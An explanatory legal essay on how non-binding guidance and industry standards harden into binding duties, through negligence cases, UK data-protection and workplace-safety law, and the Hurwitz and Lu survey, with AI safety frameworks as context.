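# How non-binding technical guidance becomes binding through open-textured legal duties

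## Open-textured duties, soft law and the four routes between them

Legislators write many duties in general words, requiring a firm to take "appropriate measures", a driver to use "reasonable care" or a factory to apply the "best available techniques". Such duties are open-textured, meaning that they are binding but someone has to decide case by case what they require. Courts and regulators often do so with the help of soft law, which consists of written norms that are not binding in themselves, such as official guidance, industry standards, codes of practice and companies' own policies. Hardening is the process by which such a document comes to determine, wholly or partly, whether someone has broken a binding duty. It has long occurred in negligence and workplace safety law, and is now relevant to frontier safety frameworks, the documents in which developers of the most capable AI models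 set out how they will assess and limit severe risks.

A British data breach illustrates the process. Article 32(1) of the UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR) requires organisations that handle personal data to take "appropriate technical and organisational measures" to secure it. The article mentions encryption and regular testing but not multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. In August 2022 attackers used only a username and password to log in to a system run by Advanced, a software supplier to the National Health Service, and took the data of 79,404 people. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, fined the company £3,076,320. Its *Penalty Notice* (2025) quotes guidance by Citrix, the maker of the remote-access software involved, by the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a state agency,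 and by the ICO itself. The guidance from all three had recommended multi-factor authentication but did not bind Advanced. The ICO nonetheless concluded that the company had missed accepted industry standards and so had broken Article 32. It found further breaches in the way Advanced scanned for software flaws and patched them. Advanced settled and agreed not to appeal, so no tribunal tested the reasoning.

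### Open texture

The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart established the idea of open texture in legal theory. *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, the seventh chapter of his book *The Concept of Law* (1961), gives the example of a rule forbidding vehicles in a park. A motor-car is plainly a vehicle, but a bicycle, roller skates or an electric toy car shares only some of its features. Rules of interpretation will not remove the doubt, because they too consist of general words. Whoever applies the rule has to choose, by judging whether the new case is enough like the plain one in the respects that matter.

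Hart traced this to two human limits. Rule-makers cannot foresee every combination of facts, so they have not fully settled what they want. Whoever wrote the park rule decided that quiet matters more than the convenience of motorists, but never weighed quiet against a child's pleasure in a toy car, so a judge has no earlier decision on that point to discover. Hart did not think more detailed drafting was the cure, because a legislature that fixes the answer in advance does so without knowing the cases to come.

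Lon Fuller, Hart's critic at Harvard, thought that even the plain cases were less plain than this. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, Fuller (1958) answered an earlier version of the argument with a counterexample, retold by Schauer (2008), in which some patriots want to mount a military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, but whether a rule made for the sake of peace and quiet should keep it out is a separate question. The objection has some force against "vehicle" and much more against "appropriate", which has hardly any content until one asks what the measures are appropriate for.

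"Appropriate" and "reasonable" are vaguer than "vehicle", because they have clear cases only at the extremes, while most cases of "vehicle" are clear. In November 2026 the ICO applied the words it had used against Advanced to a quite different failing. According to the ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* (2026), the British interior ministry had launched a border watch-list system without a proper way for staff to report wrong entries and get them corrected, and officers wrongly detained people for extra checks as a result. Few readers would have guessed that "technical and organisational measures" covers both a login screen and a channel for correcting mistakes.

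Hart described two ways legal systems handle duties this vague. A legislature may require, say, "safe systems of work" and appoint an expert body to specify what that means for each industry, with no penalties until it has done so. Or it may leave people to strike a reasonable balance themselves, subject to correction by a court, as the law of negligence does with "due care". People may then learn what the duty required only after breaching it. Soft law often hardens in situations between these two, where an expert body with no power to bind anyone has written specific guidance and a court or regulator later uses it to judge conduct.

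### Rules, standards and their costs

Why would a legislature choose vague words when it could write precise ones? The usual starting point is an economic answer by the legal scholar Louis Kaplow. For Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, the two differ in timing. A rule has its content before people act, as a numerical speed limit does. A standard acquires its content afterwards, when an adjudicator decides whether a given speed was excessive. ("Standard" in this sense means an open legal test, and should not be confused with the technical standards of engineering bodies.)

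Rules cost more to create than standards, because someone has to investigate the problem and fix the answer in advance, but they cost less to apply. Under a standard, each person who wants to obey must predict the answer, and each adjudicator must work it out afresh. If *D* is the extra cost of drafting a rule, *s* the saving each time somebody applies it, and *n* the number of times it is applied, the rule is cheaper when *n* × *s* is greater than *D*. Rules are therefore the cheaper choice for frequent and similar conduct, and standards for rare or varied conduct. People are also more likely to act as lawmakers intend under a rule if finding out what it requires costs them less than predicting how a standard will apply.

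Kaplow also distinguished when a law's content is decided from how complex that content is. A single speed limit catches some safe drivers and misses some dangerous ones because it is a simple rule. A legislature could instead write a complex rule with many exceptions and still decide all of it in advance.

Non-binding guidance changes this calculation. Data security seems suited to rules when judged by *n*, since every organisation that holds personal data has to work out what is "appropriate", but to standards when judged by *D*, since the technology changes and the organisations range from village surgeries to banks. Guidance gives firms an answer before they act, at a fraction of the cost of legislation. The answer is less reliable than a rule because the adjudicator can depart from it. Guidance is cheap partly because it can be issued without the procedures a legislature would have to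 follow, and skipping them causes much of the later legal trouble.

### What soft law is, and whether it is law

The term "soft law" comes from international law and has no agreed definition, as Shelton (2008) acknowledges in *Soft Law*. Shelton's working definition covers any written international instrument, other than a treaty, that contains principles or other statements of expected behaviour. For the European Union, Láncos (2022), in *The Many Facets of EU Soft Law*, regards Francis Snyder's definition as perhaps the most widely accepted. Snyder defines soft law as rules of conduct in instruments that lack binding force as such, but that may have indirect legal effects and aim at practical ones. His definition fits domestic guidance equally well.

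Many kinds of organization write non-binding guidance. Regulators and other public agencies issue it. Standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publish consensus standards, which are technical documents on which their members have agreed. Trade groups write codes for their own members, and Láncos counts the work of Europe's advertising self-regulators as soft law. Individual companies write manuals, recommendations and policies. In the Advanced case, the ICO cited an ISO standard on information security alongside advice from the NCSC and Citrix. These organizations differ in expertise and in what they stand to gain, and a court may weigh their texts accordingly. Industry custom, meaning what firms in a trade usually do, often serves the same purpose without being written down.

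Some lawyers think the category of soft law is a mistake. In *Towards Relative Normativity in International Law?*, the French international lawyer Prosper Weil (1983) observed that writers used "soft law" both for binding rules too vague to compel anyone in practice and for precise provisions that never became binding. He preferred to keep the term for the vague rules. In his view, the non-binding provisions "are simply not law at all", and using one name for both invited confusion.

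In *International Soft Law*, Guzman and Meyer (2010) defend the category but concede that no definition is objectively correct. They apply the term to non-binding rules or instruments that inform the understanding of binding ones, or that amount to promises and so create expectations about future conduct. They see a continuum from fully binding treaties to purely political positions, with soft law fading out as commitments weaken. Their main argument is that non-binding texts do have legal consequences. As a domestic parallel, they note that American courts routinely consult congressional committee reports when interpreting statutes, though nobody considers the reports law. Shelton takes a middle position, calling "soft law" a misnomer for non-binding texts but using it for convenience.

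Much of this disagreement is about words. Weil denied that such documents are law, Guzman and Meyer argue that they have legal effect, and both can be right. Weil's distinction is also worth keeping, because hardening typically combines a binding duty too vague to apply on its own with a precise text that lacks authority, the two things he wanted to keep separate. Placing a document on a continuum from soft to hard is less helpful, because a firm learns little from it about what will happen if it ignores the document. To predict that, the firm needs to know which of four mechanisms would make the document count against it.

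### The four routes

**Evidence.** A court or regulator treats the document as evidence of what the duty required, as the ICO did when it cited NCSC guidance to show the state of the art, the level of protection achievable at the time. The decision-maker chooses how much weight to give it. The accuser still has the burden of proof, and the ICO had to find that a breach by Advanced was more likely than not. In practice, some of that burden shifts to the firm. The ICO held Advanced's lack of evidence of regular scanning in its health-care systems against it. Once a regulator can point to several publications that recommend a measure, a firm that gives no reason for omitting it will probably lose. The document doesn't set a minimum, since a firm may show that it achieved the same protection by other means. Following it isn't a full defence either, because the firm's particular risks may have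 called for more.

The regulator's reading need not be final, either. Rose (2026), in *Law firm fails in appeal against £60k fine for major data breach*, reports that a tribunal made its own finding that DPP Law, an English firm, had failed to take appropriate measures. Attackers had used an administrator account from 2001 with unrestricted access to the network and a password the firm did not know. They stole data on 682 clients, which appeared on the dark web. The tribunal called the risk reasonably foreseeable, and the passages Rose quotes cite no technical guidance. This was presumably an extreme example of Hart's clear cases, which a decision-maker can decide without such guidance.

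In the **presumption** route, a statute gives the document its weight. Under Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, for example, a prosecutor who shows that an employer departed from a relevant approved code of practice proves the breach, unless the employer satisfies the court that it complied in some other way. The legislature decides that codes count, an official body approves the particular code, and the court judges any rebuttal. The burden therefore shifts to the defendant, and the code works as a minimum from which a firm may depart if it can justify doing so. Other statutes give a firm that followed the document a rebuttable defence, presuming that it complied unless its accuser shows otherwise. A safe harbour goes further and protects those who follow a named standard from some or all liability.

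Through **incorporation**, a law or permit adopts the document's content. For example, an environmental agency may copy an emission limit from a technical guide into a factory's permit. Shelton describes the same step on a larger scale, where states model domestic legislation on non-binding international norms. The legislature or agency decides in advance what is required, so the accuser has to prove only that the factory exceeded the limit, not that it acted unreasonably. The limit is now a true minimum, and meeting it satisfies that requirement but is not by itself a defence to a claim under another duty, such as negligence.

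**Promise.** An organisation can bind itself by what it publishes. If a company tells customers that it encrypts their data and does not, a consumer protection authority may treat the statement as deceptive, even if no law required encryption. The company chooses what to promise, but a court or regulator decides what the statement meant and whether the company kept to it. The accuser has to prove both the statement and the departure from it. The promise sets only a minimum, so keeping it is no defence if the law demanded more. A company can reduce its exposure by promising less or writing more vaguely, which creates an awkward incentive. Guzman and Meyer include promises in their definition of soft law because promises shape expectations, though they mean promises between states.

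A document can take more than one of these routes. A safety policy may first bind the firm that wrote it as a promise, then serve as evidence of industry custom against a competitor that has no similar policy. Legislators may later write it into a statute once enough firms have adopted similar policies.

### Why legislators leave the gap and officials fill it with documents

Kaplow's cost argument explains part of the legislators' behaviour, and ignorance explains more. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) recommend that policymakers regulating frontier AI begin mainly with high-level principles, supervise closely how developers comply, build up expertise in government, and move towards specific rules over time. They assume that the risks are poorly understood and changing fast, that many safety practices are immature, and that regulators know too little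 to write detailed rules but enough to judge whether a company's practices are adequate. The recommendation depends heavily on the last assumption, which is not obviously true of a regulator with few technical staff. They acknowledge that anyone who rejects the assumptions might prefer more rules from the start.

Negotiators also use open wording when they disagree, because they can often agree on a phrase that hides the disagreement. Shelton gives the example of a clause on traditional knowledge in the Convention on Biological Diversity, which is nearly self-contradictory because the parties disagreed on fundamentals. They later drafted non-binding guidelines to work out what the treaty had left unresolved.

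Judges and officials have to decide cases despite this gap, and they often lack a number to apply. A judge cannot work out from the word "appropriate" how often a company should scan its systems or how quickly it should install an urgent update. The NCSC had published figures for both: a scan at least once a month, and fourteen days for critical updates under its Cyber Essentials certification scheme. The ICO cited both against Advanced. A published figure also helps with consistency, because the next firm will face the same one.

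Documents also appeal to anyone who must judge conduct in hindsight, because they existed beforehand. Citrix published its advice in 2016 and the NCSC in 2018, years before the attack, so Advanced could hardly complain that the ICO had invented the benchmark afterwards. This partly satisfies the principle of fair notice, that nobody may be punished under a rule whose content they could not have known. However, one of the texts that the ICO relied on was its own guidance on passwords, so the body imposing the fine had also written part of the test. The ICO also found an infringement running from May 2018 to August 2022, but the version of Cyber Essentials that it quoted dates from January 2022. A company that fought such a fine would want to know what the scheme had required in the years before.

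## Negligence courts and industry standards, from 1932

To win a negligence case, an injured person must prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. Defendants often argue that they did what everyone else in their trade does. The leading American decision on this argument is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, considered whether coastal tugs needed radios.

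### The tugs without radios

In March 1928 the tugs *Hooper* and *Montrose* were towing coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York, three to each tug. Around midnight on 8 March, in fair weather, they passed the Delaware Breakwater, where they could have sheltered. A gale rose the next morning, and off Atlantic City, sixty or seventy miles further north, the last barge in each tow got into trouble. Rescuers took the crews off, but both barges sank. The owners of the coal sued the barge company, and the barge company sued the owner of the tugs.

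The weather bureau at Arlington broadcast forecasts at ten in the morning and ten in the evening. The masters of four other tows put in at the breakwater partly because of the morning forecast, which predicted increasing winds. The *Hooper* and the *Montrose* received neither forecast because the only radios on board were the masters' private sets, which did not work. The evening forecast was worse, and the master of the *Montrose* admitted that he would have taken shelter if he had heard a report like it.

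The tug owner's best argument was that tug companies did not generally supply radios, and only one line did. Judge Learned Hand replied that common practice is usually reasonable but is never the measure of what is reasonable, since "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. He wrote that courts have the last word, and that some precautions are so imperative that a defendant is not excused for omitting them even if everyone else does too. A radio was cheap and fairly reliable, and tugs towing half a mile of heavy barges had no other way to learn of some dangers. The court held the tugs liable, along with the barges, whose pumps had failed.

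Hand found that there was "no custom at all" about radios, since some tugs had them and some did not. He could therefore say that the careful owners were right and the others "too slack" without condemning a universal practice. One line's practice was enough to show that the precaution was workable. The tugs were also liable, strictly speaking, for unseaworthiness, a concept of maritime law, but later courts have applied the reasoning to negligence in general. A federal court in Wisconsin cited it as recently as 2023, in *Leibfried v. Caterpillar*.

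In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Washington Supreme Court held ophthalmologists negligent for not testing a patient under forty for glaucoma, although their profession did not routinely test people that young. The decision is unusual because courts normally let the medical profession's own practice define the care a doctor owes.

### Hand's formula

Fifteen years later, in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Hand gave a method for deciding whether a trade has lagged. In January 1944 men from a tug readjusted the mooring lines of six barges in New York harbour, and the barges broke loose. One of them, the *Anna C*, struck a tanker, whose propeller holed her, and she sank with a cargo of flour. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept her afloat, but nobody knew she was leaking because her bargee, the man employed to look after her, had gone ashore the previous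 afternoon.

Hand went through thirteen earlier decisions about absent bargees and found no general rule in them. He thought there could not be one, because the owner's duty depends on three variables: the probability *P* that the barge will break away, the gravity *L* of the resulting loss, and the burden *B* of adequate precautions. The owner is liable for omitting a precaution when

*B* < *P* × *L*.

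Hand put no figures into the formula, so these are invented. Suppose that an unattended barge has a 1 in 500 chance of sinking on a busy working day, that a sinking costs $50,000, and that a bargee costs $20 a day. The expected loss, *P* × *L*, is $100, so the owner ought to pay for the bargee. If the chance on a quiet night is only 1 in 5,000, the expected loss falls to $10 and the owner may let him go ashore. Both results assume that a bargee would prevent every sinking. If he would prevent only one in ten, he saves $10 on average on the busy day, which is less than he costs. The right-hand side should therefore be the loss that the precaution would avert rather than the whole expected loss.

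The court held only that the barge owner should have had a bargee aboard during daylight working hours, and it made the owner bear a third of the damage from the sinking. Hand expressly left open whether a harbour custom of leaving barges unattended at night might determine if a bargee was required then. He therefore allowed custom a larger role than his famous passage about lagging trades suggests.

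Judges and juries rarely have numbers for the three variables, but they often have documents and evidence of industry practice that are relevant to each. An accident bulletin is evidence of *P* and *L*, and competitors' existing use of a precaution is evidence that *B* is bearable.

### How custom and statutes reach a jury

In an American jury trial, the judge decides whether the jury may hear about a custom or standard, and the jury then decides how much it proves. A landlord's case shows both steps. In July 1976, Vincent Trimarco was getting out of his bath in a New York apartment when the glass door shattered and cut him severely. The door was ordinary glass but looked the same as safety glass. His expert testified that builders had commonly used shatterproof materials for bathroom enclosures since the early 1950s. Trimarco also showed that safety organisations and federal agencies had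 published warnings about plain glass in such places. The landlord's manager agreed that, since at least 1965, landlords had customarily fitted safety glass when they replaced a door.

An intermediate court dismissed the case, but New York's highest court held in *Trimarco v. Klein* that this evidence was enough for a jury (Fuchsberg, 1982). Fuchsberg explained that custom is strong evidence because it reflects the experience of many people, shows that a precaution is practicable and gives others the chance to learn of it. A custom need not be universal, but it must be fairly well defined in the same line of business. It is not conclusive, because customs vary in merit, and the jury must also find the custom reasonable.

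Trimarco still lost his $240,000 judgment and faced a new trial on liability. The trial judge had let the jury hear about a New York statute that required safety glass meeting a standard of the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private body that oversees voluntary standards. The statute covered only glass installed from July 1973, and Trimarco's door was older. Fuchsberg held that the statute could only prejudice the landlord and that the judge should have excluded it. The jury could still properly hear about the safety bulletins, although they were not binding.

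If the statute had covered the door, Trimarco might have relied on negligence per se, the doctrine under which breaking a safety statute can itself establish a failure to take reasonable care. The legislature must have meant to protect people like the plaintiff from the kind of harm that occurred (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026, *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*). Driving at night without the lights required by statute is a standard example. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), a patient injured by an unlicensed practitioner could not prove negligence just by pointing to the missing licence, because it had no logical connection with careless treatment.

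The doctrine does not make compliance with a statute proof of reasonable care. A statute sets a minimum, and a driver who keeps to the speed limit in thick fog may still be careless. Hurwitz and Lu warn AI companies about this, since many of them probably hope that official standards will protect them from lawsuits. Federal law can occasionally provide that protection by displacing state claims. The US Supreme Court found that it had done so in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), where a lawsuit would have undermined a federal car-safety standard that deliberately allowed several designs. Courts are reluctant to find that federal law displaces state claims without a clear sign that the legislature or regulator intended it to.

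The same technical requirement can therefore have different effects depending on how it reaches the court. In *Saunders v. Consumers Energy* (2022), a maritime case in Michigan, a federal court treated a private electrical safety code and the company's internal standards only as evidence of negligence, so the code took the evidence route described earlier. The company's failure to comply with a condition in its Army Corps of Engineers permit, an example of the incorporation route, supported a finding of negligence per se.

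### When the jury may not hear about compliance

Industry standards carry less weight in product liability cases than in negligence cases. Under strict liability, the seller of a defective product must pay for the harm it causes, however careful the seller was. Proof that a manufacturer followed industry standards tends to show care, so a court may regard it as irrelevant.

Pennsylvania's courts take that view. Michael Sullivan was seriously injured when the platform of a six-foot mobile scaffold gave way under him. He claimed that users could accidentally turn the pins that held the platform in place. Werner, the manufacturer, and Lowe's, the retailer, wanted an expert to testify that the design met ANSI standards and the rules of the federal workplace safety agency, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). The trial judge excluded the testimony. Sullivan dropped his negligence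 claim at trial, which left only strict liability. During deliberations, the jurors asked whether OSHA inspects every product on the market, and the judge told them not to consider OSHA in any way. When they asked to examine a scaffold, the defence lawyers had to cover its certification labels with exhibit stickers. The jury awarded $2.5 million.

Mundy's (2023) lead opinion for the Pennsylvania Supreme Court in *Sullivan v. Werner Co* upheld the judgment. She reasoned that evidence of compliance gives the jury no information about the scaffold itself and draws attention to the manufacturer's conduct. An older Pennsylvania argument for excluding such evidence is that a defective design may be widespread in an industry. Hand made a similar point about lagging trades, but he considered the custom before finding it inadequate, whereas Pennsylvania keeps such evidence from the jury.

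Only three justices of the Pennsylvania Supreme Court supported the lead opinion in *Sullivan v. Werner Co*, as the law firm DLA Piper (2024) notes, so Hurwitz and Lu overstate the exclusion when they describe it as a holding of the court. Justice Donohue (2023) supplied the fourth vote for the result in a concurring opinion, on the narrower ground that the defendants had given the trial judge almost no information and had not even put the text of the standards into the record. She wanted to know who had written the ANSI standard, who had certified that the scaffold met it, and whether it only restated what manufacturers were already doing.

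Donohue illustrated her worry with another case, in which an institute of ladder manufacturers and suppliers had paid for the ANSI ladder standard. No interest group could hold more than a third of the seats on the committee, but manufacturers tested their own ladders under what amounted to an honour system. The standard was also based on current designs. If a standard only records what firms already make, compliance shows little more than that a firm resembled its competitors. Her questions would be just as useful in a negligence case, where the jury has to decide how much a standard proves.

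Most American courts are more permissive. Faegre Drinker's *Pennsylvania Stays in a Minority of Two States in Prohibiting Evidence* counts Pennsylvania as one of only two states that prohibit such evidence, and adds that the split vote leaves the rule uncertain. The latest version of the Restatement, the American Law Institute's influential summary of American law, treats compliance with a safety statute as relevant in a design case but not as a bar to liability. California allows evidence of industry custom for limited purposes, such as showing the cost and feasibility of another design.

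### What 107 cases suggest

These are individual cases, some of them famous because they were unusual. Hurwitz and Lu tried to find out what courts ordinarily do with standards. They searched Westlaw, a commercial database of American law, for reported decisions in which phrases such as "industry standard" or "technical standard" appeared near "liability". Other searches paired the names of standards bodies with terms from product liability, such as "feasible alternative design". They then read the results and kept the decisions that discussed in substance how a standard bore on the outcome. The remaining 107 cases involved ladders, forklifts, power lines and bicycle helmets, among other things.

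Hurwitz and Lu's main finding is that compliance with a standard is almost never conclusive, and that non-compliance is rarely enough by itself to establish liability. In *Bhoodai v. Employers Assurance* (2022), for instance, a federal court in Georgia let jurors hear about ISO standards but would not tell them that a violation automatically meant a breach. Hurwitz and Lu were most surprised by how often the parties disputed whether the jury should hear about a standard, or whether an expert had used it properly, rather than whether the standard defined reasonable care.

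The survey has limits, several of which its compilers acknowledge. It covers only reported decisions, mixes jurisdictions with different rules, and is too small for econometric analysis. It also gives no count of how many cases fell on each side, so "almost never" and "rarely" are a reader's impressions, not measured rates. The search terms favoured cases where someone contested a standard's role, and would miss disputes that settled because the standard made the outcome obvious.

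The article's use of AI also calls for some caution. After a human review had produced case summaries, memos and detailed outlines, the researchers gave this material to ChatGPT 5.2 Pro, an OpenAI model, to look for further patterns and draft the parts on the survey and on AI liability. They then revised the drafts. To check the model's work, they asked whether it was making anything up, and also told it that at least one citation was false and asked it to find an example. Some errors remained. One footnote cites a Michigan case called *Estate of Hicks v. Church Ins. Co.*, which merges the names of two unrelated cases cited elsewhere in the article and carries the database number of one of them. Another attributes the phrase "collective and cumulative learning" to *The T.J. Hooper*, but Hand did not use it. A lawyer should check any individual case before relying on it. The overall finding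 is safer to rely on because it agrees with what Hand and Fuchsberg wrote decades earlier.

For predicting what a standard will do in a particular case, Hurwitz and Lu offer seven questions, given here with examples from their survey:

1. What kind of claim is it? Industry standards say little about a manufacturing defect, where the test is whether an item departed from its own intended design. They may help a jury to judge the design.
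2. What is the standard supposed to prove? A party may use it to show a duty, a breach, the feasibility of a safer design, knowledge of a risk, a user's own fault or the falsity of a company's claims. It may also affect punitive damages.
3. Where did it come from? The court in *Bhoodai* trusted the ISO standards partly because of how ISO develops them. In *Fayerweather v. Menard* (2003), a Wisconsin court was less impressed by ANSI standards after hearing evidence about who sat on the committee.
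4. Does it apply to this defendant and this risk? OSHA rules are addressed to employers, so some courts have refused to let plaintiffs use them against manufacturers.
5. When was it published? A Mississippi court held in *Fillingane v. Siemens* (2002) that an engineering standard from 1975 could not by itself prove what the industry had known in 1974. Later standards may still help to show that a safer design was feasible.
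6. Is the real argument about an expert witness? Judges may exclude experts who mention a standard without applying it to the facts.
7. Does the standard have more force than evidence? A statute may attach a presumption to compliance, or federal law may displace the claim.

A "no" to the last question means that the standard stays on the evidence route, and the other six then largely determine its weight.

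Company policies are a special case because a firm chooses their content. In *Saunders*, the utility's internal standards were relevant but not decisive. In *Rupolo v. Oshkosh Truck* (2013), the parties disputed whether OSHA and ANSI standards formally applied, but a company's documents referred to them, which supported an inference that the company regarded them as relevant to its work. If a firm increases a risk by departing from its own safety practice, the departure may also be evidence of negligence.

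Turning a policy into a duty is much harder. Plaintiffs sometimes argue that a company that announced it would follow certain practices had voluntarily undertaken to protect them. Hurwitz and Lu report that courts typically also require that somebody relied on the undertaking or that the company's conduct increased the risk. In 2017, a federal court in Kansas rejected such an argument in litigation over Syngenta's genetically modified corn, where the alleged undertaking was to comply with an industry policy and the plaintiffs had suffered only economic loss. An injured stranger who never read a company's safety policy will therefore usually do better to use it as evidence of what the company knew and could have done, rather than as the source of a duty.

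### Are voluntary AI standards already a baseline?

Fryc, in *Incentives or Obligations?*, an article for the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, makes a bolder claim about AI. It concerns documents such as the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, which is voluntary guidance on identifying and controlling the risks of AI systems. According to Fryc, courts already use frameworks like this one to define the standard of care, so that compliance is becoming a baseline for reasonable conduct even in states without AI legislation. (Several state statutes also name such frameworks, but that is a different route.)

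The cases cited in support do not go that far. Six of the seven decisions that Fryc cites on litigation date from between 1994 and 2021, so they cannot have applied the NIST framework, which was published in January 2023. Fryc cites the seventh, a 2025 ruling in a suit against the chatbot company Character Technologies, only to show that plaintiffs are treating chatbots as defective products. The older decisions are useful by analogy. In *Cook v. Royal Caribbean Cruises* (2012), for example, a federal court in Florida said that advisory guidelines are admissible on the standard of care "while not conclusive".

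Both sides cite *Elledge v. Richland/Lexington School District Five* (2000), a South Carolina decision. Fryc quotes it to show that industry standards are often highly probative of the standard of care, while Hurwitz and Lu cite it to show that a standard may be admissible even if the defendant never formally adopted it. These readings are compatible, and neither makes a voluntary standard a baseline that every firm must meet. Fryc also suggests that following NIST or ISO standards could decide most strict liability cases about AI. This is harder to defend, since a Pennsylvania jury might not hear about those standards. Fryc's three examples on punitive damages are exceptions in which following industry standards did not protect a manufacturer.

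The cases Hurwitz and Lu collected cannot settle the question either, because hardly any concern AI and the survey omits unreported rulings. Their closest example is *Benavides v. Tesla* (2025), about a fatal crash involving Tesla's driver-assistance system. The judge let Tesla rely on an engineering body's voluntary classification of automated driving, but the jury still ordered the company to pay more than $240 million. One verdict is weak evidence, especially since the classification doesn't prescribe precautions, but it fits the general pattern that courts admit standards as evidence without treating them as decisive.

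The weaker version of Fryc's claim, that ignoring a recognised standard is becoming riskier, is partly right. A voluntary standard doesn't have to be conclusive to hurt a defendant. In *Kreuzmann v. Seda France* (2012), a voluntary standard for warnings helped a plaintiff show a genuine dispute for trial, and a company facing a trial has more reason to settle. Hurwitz and Lu nonetheless expect courts to be wary of AI standards as evidence of good practice, because standards bodies are writing them before the industry has much experience of accidents. This is persuasive as far as custom is concerned. Custom is good evidence largely because it reflects what many people have learned, and a framework drafted before that learning is weaker evidence.

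Evidence that a precaution is feasible does not depend on long experience in the same way. Only one tug line had supplied radios in 1928, and Hand treated that as enough evidence. If one AI developer already runs a particular safety test at modest cost, a plaintiff can use that fact against a competitor that does not, even if no standards body has recommended the test. The plaintiff would still have to show that the test addressed the risk that materialised and would probably have prevented the harm.

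## Safety statutes that give codes and standards legal weight, from 1970

In an American negligence case, the jury decides how much weight to give a technical standard. A legislature can decide part of this in advance, as Parliament did for British workplaces in the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*. Section 2(1) requires every employer to ensure the health, safety and welfare of its employees "so far as is reasonably practicable". Parliament intended regulations and approved codes of practice to gradually replace the older safety statutes, leaving most of the detail to later documents.

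### What "reasonably practicable" requires

The usual test of what is "reasonably practicable" comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a Court of Appeal decision about a miner killed when part of an underground roadway fell on him. *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, still quotes the decision. The employer weighs the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it. It may omit the precaution only if there is a "gross disproportion" between them, with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice.

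This requires more of an employer than Learned Hand's formula did of a barge owner. If a precaution costs £120 a day and would avert an expected loss of £100 a day, Hand's formula allows the owner to omit it. Under *Edwards* the employer would probably have to pay for it, because £120 is not grossly more than £100. The court did not say what ratio would count as gross.

Section 40 of the 1974 Act also places the burden of proof on the accused employer, who must show that doing more was not reasonably practicable. In February 1975 an MP asked the government to move this burden to the prosecution. The minister, Harold Walker, refused, saying that defendants would already have had to consider what was practicable as part of their duty (Hansard, 1975). In *R v Davies* (2002) the Court of Appeal held that section 40 was compatible with the presumption of innocence.

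### How an approved code works in a prosecution

Section 16 of the 1974 Act lets HSE approve codes of practice that give practical guidance on the statutory duties or on safety regulations. HSE may write a code itself or approve all or part of one written by someone else, such as a trade body. It must consult the government departments and other bodies it thinks appropriate, then obtain the Secretary of State's consent. It must also issue a written notice identifying the code, the date approval takes effect and the legal provisions the code covers. Revisions follow the same procedure, and HSE needs the Secretary of State's consent to withdraw approval. A minister is therefore accountable for each code, though Parliament does not vote on it.

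Section 17 sets out what a breach of the code proves. Suppose that an approved code tells employers to test the guard on a certain kind of press at the start of every shift, and that a press with a faulty guard injures an operator. The case would go as follows:

1. The prosecutor shows that the code was in force at the time for the provision the employer allegedly broke. Breaking the code is not an offence in itself, so the charge has to rest on that provision.
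2. The court decides whether the part about testing guards is relevant to the charge. If so, the prosecutor may use it in evidence.
3. The prosecutor proves that the employer did not test the guard.
4. The court must then treat the matter to which the test relates, here the safety of the press, as proved against the employer.
5. The employer can still escape by satisfying the court that it met the legal requirement in another way, for instance with a device that stops the press whenever the guard fails.

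Section 40 already makes the employer prove that it did all it reasonably could. Section 17 therefore matters most where the prosecutor would otherwise have to prove something difficult, such as that a system of work was unsafe, or where a regulation imposes a duty without the words "reasonably practicable". It also narrows the argument, because where a code applies, the employer has to explain why its own method met the legal requirement instead of disputing in general terms how much it should have spent on safety.

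The presumption applies only in criminal proceedings. An injured worker who sues for damages can cite the code, but only as evidence. The Act also does not cover the position of employers who follow a code, but the regulator, HSE (2024), tells them that following an approved code is enough on the specific matters it covers. Its ordinary guidance has no special status, and HSE says only that employers who follow it will "normally" satisfy the law.

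### Documents that nobody has approved

Guidance that is not an approved code also has force in practice. HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003) instructs inspectors to expect relevant "good practice" as a minimum. Good practice includes approved codes, HSE's own guidance, standards from bodies such as ISO, guidance agreed by a trade federation, and unwritten practice that is well established in an industry. Inspectors do not normally accept less protection than good practice would give, so a firm that prefers its own method has to assure them that the resulting risk is no greater.

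An inspector applying these instructions gives an unapproved trade document much the same role that section 17 gives an approved code. If the firm contests the case, however, the court need not presume anything from the document. Many firms do not contest it. HSE (2026) reported that Wedge Group Galvanizing was fined £566,666 after pleading guilty to breaching its duty to people other than its employees. The regulations require a thorough examination of lifting chains at least every six months. HSE pointed out that a trade association's code and the chain manufacturer's manual both call for an inspection before each day's use in acidic places such as galvanising works. Because the firm pleaded guilty, no court had to decide whether the daily inspection was legally required.

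HSE does not accept every industry habit as good practice. It prefers measures that remove a hazard or control it at source to protective equipment, and it considers whether they are technically feasible and worth their cost. Following good practice may not be enough where one accident could harm many people and the document does not fully cover the circumstances. The firm must then consider what else would reduce the risk and do whatever is reasonably practicable. When a standard changes, owners of existing plant must consider whether upgrading to it is reasonably practicable.

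### The noise code that protected employers

The UK Supreme Court's *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Limited* (2011) is the leading British case on whether an employer is liable when it follows official guidance and a worker is still hurt. Mrs Baker started work in a Nottinghamshire knitting factory in 1971, aged fifteen. For eighteen years the noise there averaged about 85 or 86 decibels over an eight-hour day, and it slightly damaged her hearing. A 1972 Department of Employment code of practice set a limit of 90 decibels, about two and a half times the sound energy of 86. It warned that this limit was not guaranteed to remove all risk, because some people are more susceptible than others.

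Section 17 did not apply because the noise code was older than the 1974 Act and Baker was suing for damages. She relied on negligence and on the Factories Act 1961, which required workplaces to be safe "so far as is reasonably practicable". The code was therefore only evidence, but it protected her employer for almost two decades.

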